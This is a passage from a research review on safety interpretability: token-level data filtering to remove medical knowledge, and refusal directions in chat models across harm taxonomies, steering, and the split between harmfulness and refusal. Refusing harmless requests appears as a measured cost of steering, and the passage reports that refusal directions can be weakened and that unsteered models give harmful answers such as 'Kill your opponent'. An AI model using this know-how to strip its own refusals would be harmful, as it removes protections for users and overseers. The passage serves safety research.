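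The removal therefore extended well beyond the chosen words. But a comparison with general web text, like the comparison with encyclopedia text in many unlearning studies, cannot show whether the model lost ordinary cell biology along with virology.

In the Wikipedia results, selective gradient masking and the weak filter used the same biology labels, yet neighbouring subjects lost 38 per cent of their effective training under masking and 7 per cent under the filter. Shilov and colleagues see this as robustness to label errors, arguing that the masked model learned medicine from medical articles while learning less of the biology in them. Masking would then be correcting errors in the labels. But the reserved part of the model may also have absorbed medical knowledge that merely shares features with biology, which would extend the label beyond what they meant.

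Roughly half of that gap may have neither cause, because the masked model was also 15 points behind the weakly filtered one on general subjects. Explaining the rest would require separate scores for the biological and the purely clinical passages of medical articles, but the published figures are averages over whole test sets.

Developers can read a filter's list of excluded articles before training starts, but with gradient masking they have to test the finished model to learn which knowledge was isolated. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, acknowledges that some hazardous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

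### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Part of the difficulty with Wikipedia is that each label covers a whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) labeled individual tokens. Using a large collection of educational web pages, they tried to remove medicine from models while keeping biology.

In that collection, only about 23 per cent of documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier labelled 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so a document filter has a precision of about 50 per cent. Its recall is also lower because about 77 per cent of documents contain some medical tokens and the filter drops only 18 per cent. At least 59 per cent of all documents therefore stay in the training data with some medical tokens in them.

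For example, suppose that all documents are equally long and that the ones the filter keeps are 5 per cent medical on average (an invented figure). Out of every 100 tokens, the filter removes 9 medical and 9 harmless ones and leaves about 4 medical ones, a recall of 69 per cent. Dropping more documents would raise recall but lower precision. A token filter can remove the stray medical tokens without discarding the text around them. The 23 per cent figure may be too high, because the token classifier had an error rate of about 11 per cent and some of the stray tokens are probably misclassified.

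Nobody had a large set of texts with medical labels on every token, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder:

1. They took an existing SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 latents, and had a language model describe each latent.
2. A second language model judged which descriptions were medical. After discarding latents whose descriptions fitted poorly, they had 600.
3. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these latents were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their average).
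4. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one of the latents was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. This captures a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

They required two latents because feature splitting and inaccurate descriptions make any single latent an unreliable indicator. Running the SAE on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier that reads the context on both sides of each token. Because the labels are based on the latents' activity, they can miss what the latents miss, though the classifier may learn to fill some of these gaps. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at labelling individual tokens.

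People still decide what counts as "medical". Rathi and Radford included virology, neurology and human physiology but excluded psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy. They based these choices mostly on the topics in the medical exams they later used to test the models.

The researchers filtered tokens in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. Among the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as a model trained with removal, and about 1/30 to do as well as one trained with document filtering. This comparison is biased towards token filtering, because the SAE procedure that chose which tokens to filter also chose which tokens of the medical test text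 to count.

The exam results are more independent. Models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little accuracy in biology and no noticeable accuracy in other subjects. In a separate test on smaller models, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering that removed medicine equally well.

In free-form answers to common health questions, correctness fell by a factor of 10 to 20. One model produced an answer in which bullying and social media caused botulism. Another model's answer to a question about how to tell a cold from Covid described a cold as involving a lack of heat, below about 10°C. The filter had removed the medical sense of "cold" but left the temperature sense, which a filter based on a word list could not have done.

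Token filtering depends heavily on good labels because it has no equivalent of absorption to compensate for labeling errors. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Removing more of the doubtful tokens made up for a poor classifier, but it also made the models worse at everything else, and they needed more training to recover.

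A linear probe could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well with the filtered models' representations as with an unfiltered model's. But in tests on small models, token filtering made it much harder for a probe to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Filtering therefore preserved the category but weakened the distinctions within it, which is roughly the opposite of what LEACE does with a coarse label. This is probably because the model could detect that text was unfamiliar without having learned what distinguishes one kind of unfamiliar text from another.

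## Harm categories and the directions that control refusal

Chat models learn during training to decline some requests, and steering can make them decline more. As with unlearning, someone first has to define what counts as harmful. Most work on hazardous knowledge relies on one benchmark, but researchers who study refusals can choose from many lists that sort harms into different categories.

### One request under four taxonomies

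*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) surveys lists of harm categories. BeaverTails has 14 categories, including one for animal abuse. SORRY-Bench has 44 or 45, depending on the version, in four broad groups. HarmBench has seven categories, including copyright violations, which have no category of their own in BeaverTails. CatQA has 11 categories with five subcategories each.

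*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harmful request for each CatQA category. In one, a user asks for a plan to move all their savings into a single meme stock "for a sure win". The table shows where this request would go in each list. The CatQA entry comes from the paper, and the others are inferred from the category names.

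| Taxonomy | Best match for the meme-stock request |
|---|---|
| CatQA | Tailored financial advice |
| SORRY-Bench | Potentially unqualified advice |
| BeaverTails | None (the nearest is financial crime, property crime and theft, but the plan is legal) |
| HarmBench | None except the catch-all "general harm" |

A researcher who collects harmful prompts with CatQA would include requests like this one, while one who uses BeaverTails would probably leave them out and might even count them as harmless.

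Combining datasets requires reconciling their categories. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes converting each category into a vector with a text-encoding model, then clustering the vectors. This makes the category names consistent, but the clusters reflect how the encoder groups the categories, and the chat model that must refuse the requests may group them differently.

Von Recum and colleagues also point out that most lists cover what a model *should not* do but leave out what it *cannot* do, such as answering a question that lacks necessary information. Their scheme has 16 categories that cover both, and one refusal can belong to several.

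### The prompts define the direction

The usual way to find a refusal direction is the difference-in-means method from AxBench, applied to requests:

r = mean(harmful prompts) − mean(harmless prompts)

Each mean averages the model's representations at one position near the end of the prompt. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, uses 450 harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. According to von Recum and colleagues, an uncensored language model wrote the AdvBench prompts after seeing a few examples, and nobody sorted them into categories. "Harmful" here therefore means the kinds of prompts that language model produced.

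The mix of examples determines the direction, as it did when percentages and sums of money stood for "number". Suppose that two categories, each compared with the same harmless prompts, have directions of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.4, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With equal numbers of prompts from each category, r has a similarity of 0.84 with both directions. With nine times as many prompts from one category, the similarities are 0.995 and 0.49, so r is almost the same as the larger category's direction.

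The harmless prompts matter just as much. Park and colleagues asked for help with a hidden indoor cannabis farm in one prompt and made the same request about heirloom tomatoes in its harmless counterpart, so subtracting one from the other mostly cancels the topic of indoor farming. If the harmless prompts came from Alpaca instead, r would also include whatever distinguishes talk of drugs and weapons from ordinary instructions.

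### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of eleven sets of prompts. Seven sets concern safety or policy, including SORRY-Bench's four groups, general harmful requests from the WildGuardMix dataset, and prompts from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other four sets contain requests that a model can't properly fulfil because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks (such as transcribing audio), or treat it as a person.

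Joad and colleagues computed each direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. When they drew different samples of 32 from the same category, the directions had an average similarity of at least 0.97. Directions from different categories typically had a similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma 2 9B, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between them.

The directions form two clusters, one of seven safety directions and one of four directions for missing ability or information. The published similarities average 0.71 within the first cluster, 0.64 within the second and 0.42 between them. The clusters roughly match von Recum and colleagues' division between "should not" and "cannot". SORRY-Bench's advice group, where the meme-stock request would go, is closer to the "cannot" cluster than hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics are. Its average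 similarity to that cluster is 0.56, compared with 0.43 to 0.47 for the other three.

Prompts with nearly the same label can also give noticeably different directions when they come from different datasets. Joad and colleagues took general safety requests from both WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, and all their "cannot" requests from CoCoNot. The two safety directions have a similarity of 0.66. The direction for CoCoNot's questions with no definite answer has a similarity of 0.72 with CoCoNot's safety direction, but only 0.31 with WildGuardMix's.

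### One trade-off, several styles

Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma towards refusal along each direction and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The table gives the range of refusal rates in each cluster.

| Steering strength | Safety: harmful refused (%) | Safety: harmless refused (%) | "Cannot": harmful refused (%) | "Cannot": harmless refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97 | 21–29 | 89–95 | 20–24 |
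| 30 | 95–99 | 56–82 | 91–96 | 38–40 |
| 60 | 99–100 | 96–100 | 94–100 | 47–71 |
| 100 | 100 | 98–100 | 98–100 | 88–97 |

(The first row is hard to interpret. Joad and colleagues chose the harmless requests so that the unsteered model would refuse half of them, which is more than it seems to refuse after weak steering.)

The "cannot" directions look much more selective at a strength of 60 mainly because they need more strength to have the same effect. The direction for crime at a strength of 30 made the model refuse 98 per cent of harmful requests and 66 per cent of harmless ones. The direction for treating the model as a person gave almost the same result, 100 and 66 per cent, at a strength of 60. The trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones is about the same whichever direction a developer picks.

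The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied, "I can't understand what you're saying". When steered along the direction for treating the model as a person, it answered that it was an AI and could not act in the real world. A language-model judge found that all 25 of Gemma's test refusals along this second direction cited a lack of ability. The effect was weaker in the other two models. In Llama 3, safety was the most common reason along the same direction, at 48 per cent.

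Refusal style also varies by category without steering. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models expressed empathy in 23 per cent of refusals about sex-related crimes and 8 per cent of those about hate. It also reports that the share of refusals containing an apology fell from over 90 per cent in early 2024 to between 0 and 4 per cent by early 2026 in OpenAI and Anthropic models. Studies that detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", as Park and colleagues did, could therefore undercount refusals in newer models.

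The eleven directions might reflect the prompts' topics rather than why the model refuses them. To test this, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts so that they kept their topic but invited a different kind of refusal, and then recomputed the direction. When safety prompts were rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited a lack of ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, three added between four and seven refusals of the intended kind, and two added none. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of their six tests strongly supports this.

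### A shared core

The directions have surprisingly similar effects given how different they are. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders. They looked for latents that were active more often on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless requests it answered. Many of these latents were common to all eleven categories, and others were specific to a domain or style, such as disclaimers about legal advice.

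A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that each category's direction has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part s and its own part t_c, all perpendicular to one another. The similarity between any two directions is then ‖s‖², so a similarity of 0.5 gives s a length of about 0.71. Steering along any of these directions moves the model 71 per cent as far along s as steering along s alone at the same strength. If only s affects whether the model refuses, every direction has the same effect on refusal at the same strength, though the t_c can still change the wording. A direction with a smaller shared part would need more strength to have that effect, as the "cannot" directions did.

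The evidence for the core varies in quality. Joad and colleagues ranked 16,384 latents for each of eleven categories and found that nearly 900 were in the top 1,000 for every category. But *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), a study of the same model, reports that about 91 latents are active at a time in such an autoencoder. The top 1,000 may therefore include many latents that hardly distinguish refusals from answers, which would make the overlap look larger than it is.

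Steering provides better evidence. When Joad and colleagues steered with the average direction of just ten latents per category, refusals of harmful and harmless requests again rose together. Random sets of latents had much weaker effects. Weakening safety refusals left many of the "cannot" refusals in place, which also suggests that the categories share a core with additions specific to each.

The labels of these latents depended on the texts used to describe them. A language model labelled latent 7137 as requests that lack some input or depend on outside content when it saw texts from a mixture of datasets. It labelled the same latent "Malware and doxxing requests" when it saw SORRY-Bench's crime prompts, and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" when it saw CoCoNot's unsupported requests. Someone who read only the crime label might not expect that switching the latent off could change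 how the model handles a missing audio file.

### How many dimensions refusal needs

Arditi and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a single refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested it in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* by asking how many directions are enough to control refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if adding directions improves control over it up to t directions, but hardly improves it after that.

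They compared two kinds of refusal in a Llama and a Qwen model. For safety refusals, they contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones, as Arditi and colleagues had. For "general" refusals, they contrasted responses that declined to answer harmless questions, such as one about nuclear fission and fusion, with responses that agreed to answer them. One dimension was enough to control safety refusals, but five did not fully capture general ones. Three ways of computing the directions gave different results that all worked for safety refusals, so there is no unique "refusal direction".

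The contrast sets differ in form as well as in the type of refusal. The text ends with the user's request in the safety setting but includes a whole response in the general setting. Some of the extra dimensions may therefore reflect the many ways of wording a response rather than the type of refusal. A fairer test would compute both sets of directions from prompts alone.

To look at wording directly, Khindkar and Povarova compared two kinds of request that Gemma 2 9B refuses, harmful ones and ones about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" They found one direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary questions and another that separates self-referential requests from ordinary questions. The two directions were about 75 degrees apart.

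They then added the average difference between harmful and ordinary requests to the representations of self-referential requests. The model still refused more than 80 per cent of them, but words and phrases about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the model had originally introduced itself as Gemma, an AI assistant. After the change, it responded that it could not provide information that might be used to harm others. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests changed the wording much less. Both experiments used only ten test prompts, but at the highest strength all ten self-referential requests showed the shift.

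### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that a model's judgement that a request is harmful is distinct from its decision to refuse. They compared representations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes markers added after the request. At the end of the request, the representations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the end of the prompt, by whether the model went on to refuse.

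To separate the two causally, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", even though that direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests.

A reader of their summary on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The refusal direction might produce a "No" here only because it makes negative-sounding words more likely. The authors largely accepted this and described the direction as a fairly shallow signal for producing refusal tokens. That weakens the case for calling it a "refusal" direction, but the harmfulness result doesn't depend on whether it is one. *HARC* (2026) builds on the separation by training models to link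 the two directions more closely.

The three views compare as follows.

| View | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One direction controls refusal | One dimension is enough for safety refusals in two models (Wang and colleagues) | Does not extend to refusals outside safety |
| Several directions are involved | Stable but different directions for eleven categories (Joad and colleagues), and a change of wording without a change of decision (Khindkar and Povarova) | The differences mostly affect style |
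| Harmfulness and refusal are separate | The harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm, and the refusal direction usually does not (Zhao and colleagues) | "No" is an ambiguous measure of refusal |

These views conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A model could detect harm at the end of the request, pass the result to a signal that is mostly shared across harm categories and determines whether it refuses, and use other directions to produce its reasons and wording. Harm categories would then matter less for whether the model refuses than for what it detects as harmful. Zhao and colleagues report this pattern, finding that harmfulness directions vary more by category than refusal directions do.

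### How far harm categories overlap

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories in Llama 3.1 8B. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95 per cent of the squared size of the 55 probes' weights. By this measure, the model represents racial hate, employment scams and tax planning in nearly the same way.

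However, every probe used the same ten Alpaca prompts as its harmless examples. The difference between subcategory k and those prompts is

μ_k − μ_safe = (μ_all − μ_safe) + (μ_k − μ_all),

where μ_all is the average over all the harmful prompts. The first term is the same for all 55 probes and includes anything that distinguishes CatQA questions from Alpaca instructions, such as phrasing. The probes seem to have learned some of this, because their accuracy fell from 90 per cent on held-out data to 65 per cent on other datasets, and the words that scored highest for harm included "website", "say" and "top". Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were accurate too, so a single direction does not hold everything the model represents about a subcategory.

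*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports evidence that models do distinguish the categories. A linear classifier could identify ten overlapping harm categories from the model's activations at the end of a harmful prompt, with AUROCs between 0.889 and 0.972. The average was already 0.903 in the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so vocabulary probably accounts for much of this signal. A prompt with the word "ransomware" is easy to classify as cybercrime whether or not the model treats cybercrime as a separate kind of harm.

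Park and colleagues tried to separate what is specific to a category from harm in general. They computed a direction v_c for each of CatQA's 11 main categories from 100 matched pairs like the cannabis and tomato requests, and a general direction v_g from pairs across all categories. Removing the general part leaves a residual:

residual = v_c − (v_c · v_g / ‖v_g‖²) v_g

They added each residual to the representations of harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. If a residual made harmless requests seem harmful, that would suggest the 11 categories differed in more than topic. The residuals for hate and adult content had a large effect in all three models tested. The effect was smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy, and weak or absent for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice. The categories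 ranked in a very similar order across the models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

A general harmfulness direction may therefore summarise the harmfulness of fraud well but leave out much of what the model treats as harmful about hate speech. The effects of the residuals are also consistent with the separation between harmfulness and refusal. In Qwen2.5, the residual for hate raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused the model to refuse only 1 per cent of harmless requests, while the residual for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points and caused it to refuse 7.1 per cent.

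Each residual was perpendicular to the general harm direction at the layer where Park and colleagues added it, but most residuals moved the representations towards that direction in later layers, and by more than random directions did. Later layers can turn a category-specific signal into a general one, much as BERT's later layers rebuilt erased part-of-speech tags.

The parts of a network that produce harmful content may be shared more widely across kinds of harm than the parts that recognise it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* reports that producing harmful content depends on a small set of weights that are common to different kinds of harm and separate from those used for harmless abilities.

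### Steering one category at a time

Some developers want to control harm categories separately. *SAFESTEER* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a character in a crime-themed video game who has to be able to talk about robbery but should still avoid hate speech. The method computes a difference-in-means vector for each harm category, pointing from harmful texts to harmless ones, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs. This is meant to make the model give a safe answer on the same topic without refusing. When asked for the easiest way to win a fight, one unsteered model began with "Kill your opponent", while the steered version recommended fighting fairly.

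Ghosh and colleagues tested three CatQA categories, once with harmless texts matched to the category and once with general Alpaca instructions. The table shows the best result for each case, measured as the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged unsafe.

| Model and category | No steering | Matched harmless texts | General harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B: adult content | 70 | 60 | 60 |
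| Llama 2 7B: hate, harassment and violence | 80 | 65 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B: physical harm | 80 | 55 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B: adult content | 87.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B: hate, harassment and violence | 92.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B: physical harm | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 3's zeros with matched texts came with a large drop in coherence, about one point in each category on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4. For hate, it fell from 2.97 to 1.87. Garbled answers count as safe, so part of the improvement may reflect worse writing. With general texts, coherence fell by less than half a point for hate and physical harm, and rose for adult content.

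Contrasting matched texts cancels the topic and leaves a small difference that is harder to estimate, which may be why the less specific contrast worked better. General texts leave the topic in, so the vector may move the model away from the whole subject as well as from the harm. That would make it more effective against unsafe answers but less suitable for the video game, where the character has to stay on the subject.

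The method failed most clearly on adult content in Llama 2, where neither contrast brought unsafe responses below 60 per cent. In other failures, the model wrote both sides of a conversation, described itself as a person or told a fictional story. Ghosh and colleagues suggest their examples may not have covered those hazards well enough, and say the method is too unreliable to be the only safety filter. A version that kept only the half of the examples with the largest differences did better on some BeaverTails categories. In the safety-trained chat version of Llama 2, it raised the helpfulness score for hate speech from 3.29 to 3.46 but lowered it for terrorism and organised crime from 3.30 to 3.03.

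These experiments apply each vector only to its own category, so they don't show what happens to the others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that weakening refusals in one harm category could also weaken them in others, especially where the categories' representations overlapped. A developer who changes the policy for one category therefore needs to test the others, along with harms the taxonomy may not list, such as copyright violation or animal abuse.
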